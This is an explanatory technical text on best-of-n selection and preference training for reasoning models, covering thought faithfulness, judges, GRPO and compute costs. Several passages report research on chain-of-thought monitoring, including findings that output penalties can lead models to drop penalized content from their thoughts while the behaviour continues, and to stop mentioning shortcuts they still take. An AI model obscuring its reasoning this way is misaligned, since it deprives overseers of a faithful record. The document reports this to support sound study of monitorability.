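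A thought can lead to good answers on average and still reveal little about how the model reached a particular answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured this before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

Their first measure, causal importance, shows how much the model's answer depends on the thought. They cut the thought off after each token in turn, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full thought. If $p_k$ is the probability after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, then

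$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model would say 9:05 with the same probability after any part of E's remark about crowded trains, the remark has a causal importance of zero.

Their second measure, sufficiency, shows how much an outside reader can learn from the thought. They deleted the answer from the thought and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once from the thought and the question and once from the thought alone. The thought counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. GPT-4o-mini could work out a departure time from E's thought only if it also had the question.

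Yu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. The formula of Wen and colleagues would predict this for questions that a model can learn to answer without reasoning, because the gap between $a$ and $b$ is then small and selection by answer has little effect on the thought.

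The measure of causal importance gives a low score to a thought that reaches the answer in its first line and uses the rest to check it, even if the first line was essential. The main experiments also used a small model and rule-based scoring, so the results may not hold for large models or for selection by a judge. In this setting, Yu and colleagues raised both measures either by first fine-tuning the model on a small set of good reasoning examples or by adding rewards for the measures themselves. Adding those rewards gave the same accuracy as rewarding answers alone.

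Other work concerns monitors, the people or programs that check thoughts for signs of bad behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that ordinary training gives a model no incentive to preserve information in the thought that matters only to a monitor. The paper adds a training term that discourages the model from giving its written reasoning private meanings. With this term, monitors predicted safety-related behaviour better on three benchmarks. According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, reinforcement learning made thoughts harder to monitor in some earlier studies and left them readable in others.

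### Should the judge see the thoughts?

Thought Preference Optimization hides the thoughts from the judge for practical reasons. This also lets the model write down mistakes, rough drafts and second attempts without losing points for them.

Having a judge score thoughts could also make them less honest, because a model can raise its score by writing thoughts that look good, whether or not they reflect how it reaches its answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that such training might make thoughts a less faithful record. For instance, a model might stop mentioning a shortcut it still takes.

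Hiding the thoughts reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which a penalty applied only to the output also removed most of the penalized content from the thoughts, while the behaviour it described continued. One plausible reason is that the same network writes both the thoughts and the output, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes another way this pressure can persist. If human raters see the thoughts, their preferences can enter a reward model that later scores only answers.

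One reason to show thoughts to the judge is that it can then prefer A to candidates like E and F, which a judge that sees only answers cannot do. It can also give credit to part of a thought. In one failure from *Thinking LLMs*, the user asks for a line of Python code that lists the primes up to 200. The model drafts correct code in its thought but replaces it with faulty code in its answer, then criticizes that code and starts again, still within the answer. Selection by answer would reject the correct draft along with everything after it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* adds that direct supervision of reasoning could make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

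### Methods that score thoughts

In *Chain of Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) assigned credit to individual steps. They had a model propose ten possible next steps at each point in its reasoning, then judge whether each would help to answer the question, with "likely" counting as 10 and "impossible" as 1. They repeated the judgments, averaged the scores, kept the five best steps and continued from those until the model reached an answer.

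The steps on the path that was finally selected became the chosen examples, and the alternatives at the same points became the rejected ones. For the train question, one pair might have "Subtract 25 minutes from 9:40" as the chosen step and "Walking speeds vary" as the rejected one. Both examples share everything before that step, so DPO acts only on the step itself.

Across seven datasets and three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, training raised accuracy by an average of 4.3% over the untrained models. The trained model no longer needed the search, which took more than 50 times as long per question. The method used no answer key, so any mistakes in the model's judgments could enter the training data. It can also label a good step as a rejected example, because it rejects steps that aren't on the selected path.

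Deliberative alignment has a judge read the thoughts at only one stage. OpenAI used the method to teach its reasoning models to follow safety rules, as described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). It starts with a model trained to be helpful, without safety data. For each prompt, OpenAI adds the relevant rules and has a model write a thought that refers to them, then an answer. A reward model with access to the rules filters the results by scoring prompt, thought and answer together. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall and apply the rules by itself.

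Reinforcement learning comes next and uses the same reward model. According to BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, the judge sees only the prompt and the final answer at this stage, because penalizing bad thoughts could teach the model to hide them. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, describes the same division for training against deception, where the model is fine-tuned on reasoning and actions and then rewarded only for outcomes.

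A single round of filtering probably puts less pressure on thoughts than reinforcement learning, since it only picks among texts the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can gradually lead the model to new kinds of text that the judge scores highly. Thought Preference Optimization falls between the two because it trains on fresh candidates for up to four rounds. Showing its judge the thoughts would therefore probably carry a higher risk of producing thoughts written to score well than a single filter does.

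Filtered thoughts also don't guarantee good answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models to write safety reasoning for six other models and filtered the examples with a reward model. The six models trained on these examples learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, often after a reasoned thought. For many of the prompts they failed on, more than half of eight new samples were safe.

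Pathmanathan and Huang then selected among eight candidates without using a judge to assess the text. They kept the candidate for which the trained model's internal state was least similar to the original model's. This reduced the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark.

### How well judges read long traces

Showing thoughts to a judge helps only if the judge can find the errors in them. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether judges can do this for research agents, which search for sources, reason about them and write a report. Its benchmark, REFLECT, pairs an agent's original report or trace (the record of its reasoning, tool calls and results) with a copy containing one deliberate flaw. For example, the agent may keep repeating a search without learning anything new, or invent a finding that is in none of its sources. Human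 annotators confirmed that each copy contained the intended flaw and the original did not.

Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the originals and the flawed copies separately. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score. Even the best judges succeeded on 45.7% of the pairs with flawed reasoning, 54.5% of those with flawed tool use and 47.5% of those with flawed reports. Ties counted as failures, so a judge with a result below 50% could still have favored the original more often than the flawed copy, but its scores often didn't show which was better.

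REFLECT also includes a best-of-n test, in which the judge had to score the original higher than each of four to seven flawed copies. Accuracy was lower than on single pairs, and it fell most for traces. Some decline is inevitable because the original has to win every comparison. A judge with a 46% chance of being right in each of four independent comparisons would get all four right only about 4% of the time. The real comparisons all use the same score for the original, so they aren't independent, and the decline should be smaller.

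The test is also stricter than ordinary best-of-n selection, because each flawed copy differs from the original in only one place, whereas sampled candidates usually differ more, and because a developer can benefit from a good candidate even if it is not the best. Still, the results give some support to selecting by answer. When comparing a single pair, most judges were more accurate on reports than on traces, and accuracy on reports also fell less as the number of candidates grew.

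Judges did much better when they scored one step at a time. On flawed reasoning, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% with a list of grading criteria, and from 22.9% to 56.4% without one. Part of this gain comes from the design of the test, which gave the judge the step that contained the flaw. In training, a judge would have to score every step and combine the results. Some flaws are easier to see in the whole trace. For example, judges who read the trace from beginning to end were better at detecting when an agent had summarized its findings without noticing what was missing.

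## How keeping the best candidate shifts the output, and which candidates are trained on

Keeping the candidate with the highest score makes high-scoring outputs more common. The size of this shift depends mainly on n, and a short calculation gives it however good the judge is.

### The score of the winner

For a given prompt, let $F(s)$ be the probability that a single candidate scores $s$ or less. The best of n candidates scores $s$ or less only if all n of them do. The model samples the candidates independently, so the probabilities multiply:

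$$P(\text{winner's score} \le s) = F(s)^n$$

With n = 8, the winner comes from the lower half of the model's usual outputs only if all eight candidates do, which happens 0.4% of the time. The winner comes from the top tenth 57% of the time.

The formula also gives the change in each output's probability. Let $u$ be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than a given one. If ties are rare, best-of-n makes that output $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as probable as before. Since $u$ is at most 1, selection can never make an output more than n times as probable. For n = 8, the factor is 8 for the highest-scoring output, 1 at about the 74th percentile and 0.06 at the median.

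*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the winner unchanged, so only the ranking matters. It also shows that best-of-n is the optimal solution when the reward is roughly $\log u$ and moving away from the original model is penalized. Because $\log u$ falls steeply as $u$ approaches zero, this reward discourages bad outputs more than it encourages excellent ones.

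How much the score itself rises depends on the shape of $F$. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) plotted reward-model scores for 400 answers to each of two prompts and found that a normal distribution fitted them approximately. Only the second column of this table assumes a normal distribution.

| n | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) | Judged win rate over a single candidate, without ties | Upper bound on the KL divergence |
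|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 89% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 1.84 |

Going from one candidate to two adds 0.56 standard deviations, while going from eight to sixteen adds only about a third of a standard deviation. The gain also depends on the prompt. If all its candidates score about the same, the standard deviation is small, so picking the best gains little.

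The win rate of best-of-n is the probability that the judge prefers the winner to one fresh candidate from the same model. If we draw n + 1 candidates and set one aside at random, that one is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), so without ties the best of the other n beats it with probability n/(n + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is an upper limit, because ties, which count as half a win, lower the win rate. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the judge prefers "yes", the win rate can't exceed 75% however large n is, because half of the fresh candidates are also "yes" and the winner can at best tie with them.

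### How far selection moves the outputs

The last column of the table concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the logarithm of how many times more likely best-of-n is than the model to produce an output, averaged over the outputs that best-of-n selects. It is zero if selection changes nothing. Developers try to keep it small because a model that has changed only a little has probably kept its other abilities.

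The factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ has the logarithm $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. For the winner of n candidates, $\log u$ is $-1/n$ on average, which gives

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers used it as the exact value. In the yes-or-no example, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 for n = 16 and keeps growing as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same text twice among its n samples. That is usually true of a long thought followed by an answer, but not of an answer alone to a question like "What is the capital of France?"

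For a given KL divergence, best-of-n achieves nearly the highest possible judged win rate. *Faster WIND* (2024) cites a proof of this, and Beirami and colleagues found the same in numerical examples. This is one reason to use best-of-n as a training target. However, the win rate reflects the judge's preferences, and true quality may rise by less.

### Thoughts that the model never writes

The judge can't pick a good thought that isn't among the candidates. If a model writes a certain kind of useful thought with probability p per sample, n samples contain at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For p = 5%, this probability is 34% with eight samples and 96% with 64. For p = 0.1%, it is less than 1% with eight samples and about 6% with 64.

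Raising p, the chance that a sample contains the useful thought, can help more than raising n, the number of samples. If a better thought prompt made the useful thought appear in 20% of samples, at least one of eight samples would contain it 83% of the time. This is a reason to use a specific thought prompt like the one in *Thinking LLMs*.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated sampling can go on problems with checkable answers. They call the share of problems that at least one sample solves coverage. To estimate it for k samples, they draw a larger number N, count the correct ones, C, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k includes a correct one:

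$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If one of ten samples is correct, for example, a random five of them include it half the time. Coverage is the average of this probability over all problems.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue, and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, solved 0.02% of the programming problems in CodeContests with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had had the same 0.02% chance per sample, 10,000 samples would have solved 86% of them, so the model must have had a reasonable chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest. The Pythia models, an older family with little training on code, solved none of the CodeContests problems with 10,000 samples.

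A good candidate helps only if the judge recognizes it. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of harder word problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they picked one answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

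### What repeated rounds could achieve

Training can make rare candidates more common, so they are easier to find in the next round. Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that a single sample from it resembles the winner of n samples from the original model. The simplest version is fine-tuning on the winners.

Suppose the imitation is perfect. After one round with n = 8, a single output has the score distribution $F^8$. The best of eight such outputs has the distribution $(F^8)^8 = F^{64}$, the same as the best of 64 outputs from the starting model. After t rounds with a fixed judge, the model matches best-of-$n^t$. The last column below shows the share of the thought that starts at 5%, assuming the judge always ranks candidates with this thought above the others.

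| Rounds | Equivalent n | Expected score (standard deviations above the starting mean) | Judged win rate over the starting model | Outputs with the useful thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.42 | 88.9% | 34% |
| 2 | 64 | 2.34 | 98.5% | 96% |
| 3 | 512 | 3.04 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 3.63 | 99.98% | over 99.9% |

Four rounds of eight candidates would thus be equivalent to one round of 4,096. Even in this ideal case, each round raises the score less than the one before.

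Sessa and colleagues tested repeated distillation on a model that summarizes news articles. They distilled the best of two or four candidates and replaced the starting model with the newly trained one every 1,000 steps. For comparison, they distilled the best of 4, 8 or 16 candidates from a fixed starting model. The judge's scores soon levelled off when the starting model was fixed, and sooner for smaller n, but kept rising throughout the experiment when it was replaced. Google used a refined version of the method, with n = 2, to train models such as Gemma 1.1.

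Fine-tuning on winners tends to spread a model's probability over every kind of output that might win, including some worse ones. To counter this, Sessa and colleagues added a second training term that penalizes the model for writing outputs that best-of-n would rarely select. The judge ranked outputs higher after training with both terms than after fine-tuning on winners alone.

A developer can also keep using best-of-n after training and train the model to be a good source of candidates. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes how such a model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and does so more as n grows. Training a model to give one good output doesn't reward this variety.

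### Why real rounds fall short

Thought Preference Optimization trains the model on at most one winner per prompt, so the model has to generalize from these examples to winners for other prompts. In addition, DPO trains the model only to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected candidates, not to reproduce the best-of-n distribution.

With the generic thought prompt, the gains in AlpacaEval win rate shrank from round to round, as they would even with perfect imitation. But these win rates come from a different judge and compare the model with GPT-4 Turbo, not the starting model, so they don't show how far the training fell short of perfect imitation.

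Mathematics provides more direct evidence. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, repeatedly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. A larger n produced many more pairs but no better results.

| n | Training pairs | Average score on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 17.9 |
| 2 | 5,246 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 9,692 | 21.1 |
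| 8 | 13,224 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 16,241 | 20.7 |

The trained models differ little, but a larger n clearly didn't help. It adds pairs from problems on which the model had not produced both a correct and an incorrect solution in fewer attempts. Many of these are problems the model rarely solves, and the few solutions that pass an automatic check are more likely to be wrong. Human experts rejected 28% of the solutions that passed the check for problems that needed two attempts to yield a pair, and 49% for those that needed five to eight.

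Correct solutions can also be hard to learn if they are rare. Training a model to write a correct solution 90% of the time requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least 0.37 if half of its samples are already correct, and at least 2.18 if only one in sixteen is. Rao and colleagues show that this minimum grows in proportion to the logarithm of n for solutions found once in n attempts, and argue that such large shifts make training less stable.

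Their alternative method samples only two candidates. If both are wrong, it gives the model one of the failed attempts and the right answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. A filter then removes the final answer and checks that the model can still reach it from the corrected reasoning. With 6,197 pairs, this method scored 22.2, slightly above all the versions in the table. Unlike selection, it creates a candidate that the model had not found by itself, but it needs an answer key.

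### Training on one, two or all candidates

After a round of judging, a developer can train on the winner alone, on the winner and a loser, or on every candidate. The table shows how each option uses the four answers to the train question. The last column gives the credit each candidate receives under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that Wen and colleagues analysed.

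| Candidate | Score | Winner alone | Preference pair | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave at 9:05 | 0.7 | more probable | chosen | +1.43 |
| C: leave at 9:15 | 0.5 | unused | unused | +0.39 |
| B: leave at 9:25 | 0.3 | unused | unused | −0.65 |
| D: it depends | 0.2 | unused | rejected | −1.17 |

Training on the winner alone is simple and stable, but it discards the judge's scores for the other candidates. In the experiments of Pang and colleagues, adding losers to the training gave clearly better results. But a preference pair uses only two candidates, so with a larger n most are still left out. In the example here, the pair omits B, the answer that makes the traveller miss the train. GRPO does discourage B, but it discourages D more than B because it relies on the same scores.

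As before, the credit $A_i$ of candidate $i$ is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. If ε is 0.2, making candidate A more than 1.2 times as probable brings no further benefit in that update. The last term, with weight λ, penalizes moving away from the reference model.

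DPO ignores the size of the difference between two scores, while GRPO uses the relative sizes within the group. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Bhaskar and colleagues describe, don't divide by the standard deviation. This matters when a judge barely distinguishes the candidates, because with the division, scores between 0.69 and 0.70 can produce credits as large as scores between 0.2 and 0.7. Without it, the closely spaced scores produce very small credits. If all the scores are equal, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

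### Fresh candidates at every step

Thought Preference Optimization updates the model that generates its candidates once per round, while online reinforcement learning updates it at every step. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their thinking models with online reinforcement learning, using eight candidates per prompt. Their main runs took 120 steps, and at each step the latest version of the model generated candidates for 64 prompts. Before this training, most of their models learned the format from about 6,000 examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a simulated thought and an answer.

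Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42.1 over seven benchmarks when trained with GRPO, 39.0 with PPO, an older online method, and 36.3 with DPO. The DPO pairs all came from the initial model, so part of GRPO's lead over DPO may come from its fresher candidates. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GRPO uses candidates better than DPO does.

In their own comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues report that their method averaged 35.4 on three chat benchmarks, against 27.0 for Thought Preference Optimization. When training started from a base model without the examples from Gemini, their method averaged 15.6 and Thought Preference Optimization averaged −4.6 (one of the benchmarks allows negative scores). Replacing the reward model they used as a judge with ArmoRM lowered the chat average of the thinking model trained with GRPO from 35.4 to 14.8, a larger change than either difference between the methods.

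One result was also checked by people. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the thinking model beat its counterpart without thoughts 62% of the time. This agrees with the automatic judges' results, although 50 prompts are too few to be conclusive.

Unlike in *Thinking LLMs*, the thoughts grew longer during training in a run that started from the base model, as did the answers. Selection by answer therefore doesn't always shorten thoughts. Scoring the thought together with the answer lowered the average over the seven benchmarks from 42.1 to 36.4. The team suspects that the reward model, which had learned from ordinary answers, was poor at evaluating thoughts.

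### Which candidate to reject

For methods that train on pairs, a larger n changes the loser as well as the winner. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 about 2.75. The lowest of 200 may have such an obvious fault that rejecting it teaches the model little about the difference between a good answer and an ordinary one.

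Xiao and colleagues tested how increasing n affects DPO on four models from the Llama and Mistral families. Their Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment used the same prompt dataset, judge and temperature as the main experiment of *Thinking LLMs*, but with no thoughts and only one round. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. As n rose from 5 to 200, performance on AlpacaEval fluctuated or declined. In a separate analysis of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

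They then chose seven points in the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations (σ) on either side of it. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, which made 84 trained models. The best partner for a high-scoring answer was usually one that scored close to μ − 2σ. The table shows a follow-up for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt, in which the chosen answer is always the highest-scoring one.

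| Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

With 805 test prompts, the advantage of about seven points over the minimum is too large to be due to chance alone, but the differences among the next three rows could be. The safest reading is that the rejected answer should be neither the worst nor nearly as good as the chosen one.

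Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of training on the most extreme pairs to overfitting. These pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They also argue that the loss saturates when the two scores are far apart. But the judge's scores don't enter the DPO loss, so this argument holds only if the model being trained can also separate such pairs easily. The low training loss suggests that it can.

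Finding an answer near μ − 2σ requires enough samples to estimate the distribution. The team proposes a simpler rule, which uses the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer and the best of all n as the chosen one. The worst of five is on average only about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, which is closer to μ − σ, and μ − σ did almost as well in the table. With this rule, results improved for all four models as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

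GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, again serves as a held-out check. Accuracy was 75.1% before training, 76.9% after training with 5 samples and 77.3% with 200, so the larger n added only 0.4 percentage points.

The main experiment of *Thinking LLMs* used eight candidates. The lowest of eight scores usually lies between μ − σ and μ − 2σ, so choosing the worst candidate was probably reasonable. The same rule could become a problem if a developer raised n to 100.

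### Wide margins and missing comparisons

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, May 2026) presents a theory of a related trade-off in the preference data used to train reward models. It begins with a simple case in which each pair contains the best of n candidates and a separately drawn random candidate, which is labelled as rejected even if it is better.

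When a candidate at the 90th percentile is paired with one at the median, the odds that the better one is the chosen one are $(0.9/0.5)^{n-1}$ to 1. The better one is therefore chosen 64% of the time with n = 2 and 98% of the time with n = 8. A larger n makes each comparison clearer, so a reward model needs fewer examples to learn it. The paper calls this a wider margin.

The drawback is that the data contain hardly any comparisons between two poor candidates. With n = 8, the chosen candidate is below the median in only one pair in 256. If the rejected candidate is the worst of n, the pairs concentrate even more on the two extremes, and a reward model trained on them gets little training in ranking the candidates in between.

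Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a larger n is better when preference labels are scarce, and a smaller n when labels are plentiful and generating candidates is the main expense. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, n = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8. In a test with real prompts and answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, small n matched the accuracy of large n but did not exceed it. There, 8,192 pairs with n = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with n = 16, using half as many generated answers but four times as many labels.

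In the simple case, the margin between two candidates grows with the share of outputs that score between them. Having many mediocre answers in the pool therefore helps teach a reward model to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. On a safety dataset, making low-scoring answers more common raised accuracy, while making high-scoring ones more common lowered it.

DPO uses the same kind of loss on preference pairs, so missing comparisons may also help explain why Xiao and colleagues got poor results from pairing the best and worst of many candidates. Pukdee and colleagues tested only reward models, and they list the effects on trained language models and on repeated rounds as open questions.

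## What several candidates per prompt cost

A round of best-of-n training has three costs: writing the candidates, judging them, and training on the selected ones. For one prompt, the compute is roughly

$$C = \underbrace{2M\,n\,(\ell_z+\ell_y)}_{\text{writing}} + \underbrace{J\,c_J}_{\text{judging}} + \underbrace{6M\,k\,E\,(\ell_z+\ell_y)}_{\text{training}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of parameters in the model, and $\ell_z$ and $\ell_y$ are the average lengths of a thought and an answer in tokens. $J$ is the number of judge calls and $c_J$ the compute for each call. Training makes $E$ passes over $k$ candidates. Writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approximation. Training takes about three times as many operations per token because it also computes how to change each parameter.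 The formula leaves out the compute for reading the prompt and the extra compute for very long texts.

Only the first two terms grow with n. Pointwise judging takes n calls. Pairwise judging of every pair in both orders takes n(n − 1) calls, which is 56 for eight candidates and 240 for sixteen.

### The bill for one round

*Thinking LLMs* reports that, with the specific thought prompt, the starting model wrote an average of 2,193 characters of thought and 1,300 of answer. Assuming four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, a candidate has about 873 tokens, of which 325 are the answer. The table applies the formula to one round with 5,000 prompts and n = 8. Each round uses only one of the two kinds of judging.

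| Stage | Quantity | Tokens | Model size | Compute (10^18 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 40,000 candidates | 34.9 million | 8 billion | 0.56 |
| Pointwise judging | 40,000 scores | 13.0 million | 8 billion | 0.21 |
| Pairwise judging | 280,000 comparisons | 182 million | 70 billion | 25.5 |
| Training | 10,000 candidates, ten passes | 87.3 million | 8 billion | 4.2 |

At most two of every eight candidates enter training, so at least 30,000 of the 40,000 are used only for comparison. Training still takes over seven times as much compute as writing the candidates because it makes ten passes. The gap in hours is smaller because a model writes tokens one at a time but can process a finished text all at once.

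The total compute depends most on the choice of judge. Pairwise judging takes about 120 times as much compute as pointwise judging, because it needs seven times as many calls, each call covers two answers instead of one, and the judge is almost nine times as large. This figure excludes the reasoning that the pairwise judge writes before each verdict. Doubling n to 16 would raise the total by about 15% with pointwise judging and almost quadruple it with pairwise judging.

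A developer who needs only the best and the worst candidate can use fewer comparisons. With eight candidates, the judge first compares four pairs. It then finds the best candidate with three knockout comparisons among the winners, and the worst with three among the losers. The total is ten comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders doubles this to 20, compared with 56 for all possible pairs. But one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate, whereas a full set of comparisons gives it other chances to win.

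Thoughts did not always make candidates longer. The starting model's answers averaged 2,878 characters without a thought prompt. With the generic thought prompt, thought and answer together averaged 2,516 characters, because the answers were much shorter.

### Waiting time, memory and money

Generating eight candidates in parallel takes eight times the compute of generating one, but the wait depends mostly on the length of the longest candidate and the time for judging. The wait matters to a user who needs an answer. In training, a developer cares more about how many candidates the hardware can generate per hour.

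Writing candidates in parallel takes memory. For every token it processes, a model stores intermediate results that it needs for all later tokens. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to both the number of candidates and their length (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*). For Llama-3-8B, it takes about 0.13 megabytes per token at the usual precision, so eight candidates of 873 tokens need 0.9 gigabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model's parameters. If the candidates don't fit in memory, the computer has to write them in smaller batches, which takes longer.

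All candidates for a prompt begin with the same text, so the computer can process the prompt once and reuse the stored results. Companies that sell access to models often pass on part of this saving as a lower price for cached input. Let $x$ be the full price of reading the prompt and α the fraction charged for reading it again from the cache. Reading it for n candidates then costs

$$x\,[1+\alpha(n-1)]$$

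instead of $nx$. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, use this rule to calculate the cost of coding agents, which reread a long history before each action. In one of their examples, α is 0.2 and reading costs four times as much as writing. At those prices, eight possible next actions would cost 3.5 times as much as one. For a short prompt like the train question, the saving is negligible because nearly all the cost is in the output.

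### Longer thoughts

Current reasoning models can write much longer thoughts than the models in *Thinking LLMs*. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), for instance, tested such models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. If all 40,000 candidates in a round reached that limit, they would contain 1.3 billion tokens, about 38 times as many as in the table. Eight such candidates would need 34 gigabytes of cache on a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, twice as much as its parameters need.

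That is an upper bound. If thoughts were 8,000 tokens long and answers stayed the same length, a round would contain 333 million tokens, nearly ten times as many as in the table. Training costs would grow by the same factor.

Judging would take the same amount of compute if the judge still read only the answers. Relative to the compute for writing, pointwise judging would fall from 37% to 4%, and pairwise judging would fall from 46 times to about five times. Careful judging of answers therefore adds proportionally less compute when thoughts are long, but a judge that reads the thoughts loses this advantage.

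### What an extra candidate buys

Each doubling of n doubles the compute needed to write the candidates, but the expected best score rises by less each time. Under the normal distribution used earlier, going from eight to sixteen adds about 0.04 standard deviations per extra candidate. The share of problems that at least one sample solves also grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026).

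A developer can instead spread the same number of candidates over more prompts. For example, 40,000 candidates could be eight for each of 5,000 prompts or four for each of 10,000. The second option gives twice as many preference pairs but lowers the expected best score from 1.42 to 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. It also doubles the training compute if the number of passes over the data stays the same.

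In reinforcement learning, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 with 64 candidates per prompt on grade-school maths problems. Both settings eventually reached similar accuracy. The model learned more from each prompt with 64 candidates, but needed less compute to reach a given accuracy with 5, especially early in training. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), also on reinforcement learning, varied the number of candidates per problem, problems per step and training steps within a fixed total budget of candidates. The best number of candidates per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. Together, the studies suggest starting with a small n and raising it only when the budget is large.

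### More candidates or more judging

Extra candidates help when the pool often contains no good one. If the pool usually contains a good candidate but the judge misses it, improving the judging is more worthwhile. In Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment, nearly every pool of 10,000 samples contained a correct solution, but the selection methods often missed it, so more samples could hardly have helped.

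Singhi and colleagues measured the trade-off for judges that write out their reasoning. Their judge checks each candidate $V$ times, and the average verdict is the score. If a check is λ times as long as a candidate, the cost, measured in candidates, is

$$n(1+\lambda V)$$

For the fine-tuned judge, λ is 2, so eight candidates with 32 checks each take as much compute as 520 candidates without checks. The experiments compared this with majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer and needs no judge.

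In tests by Singhi and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, the judge matched majority voting with a quarter as many candidates. But when they included the compute used for its checks, the judge needed eight times as much compute as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to improve on majority voting's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the judge needed four times as much compute to match majority voting and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%. Judging helped most on hard problems, where a correct answer may be too rare to win a vote.

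The best number of candidates grew in proportion to the compute budget raised to the power of 0.57, and the best number of checks per candidate in proportion to the budget raised to the power of 0.39. With sixteen times the budget, a developer would therefore use about five times as many candidates and three times as many checks for each.

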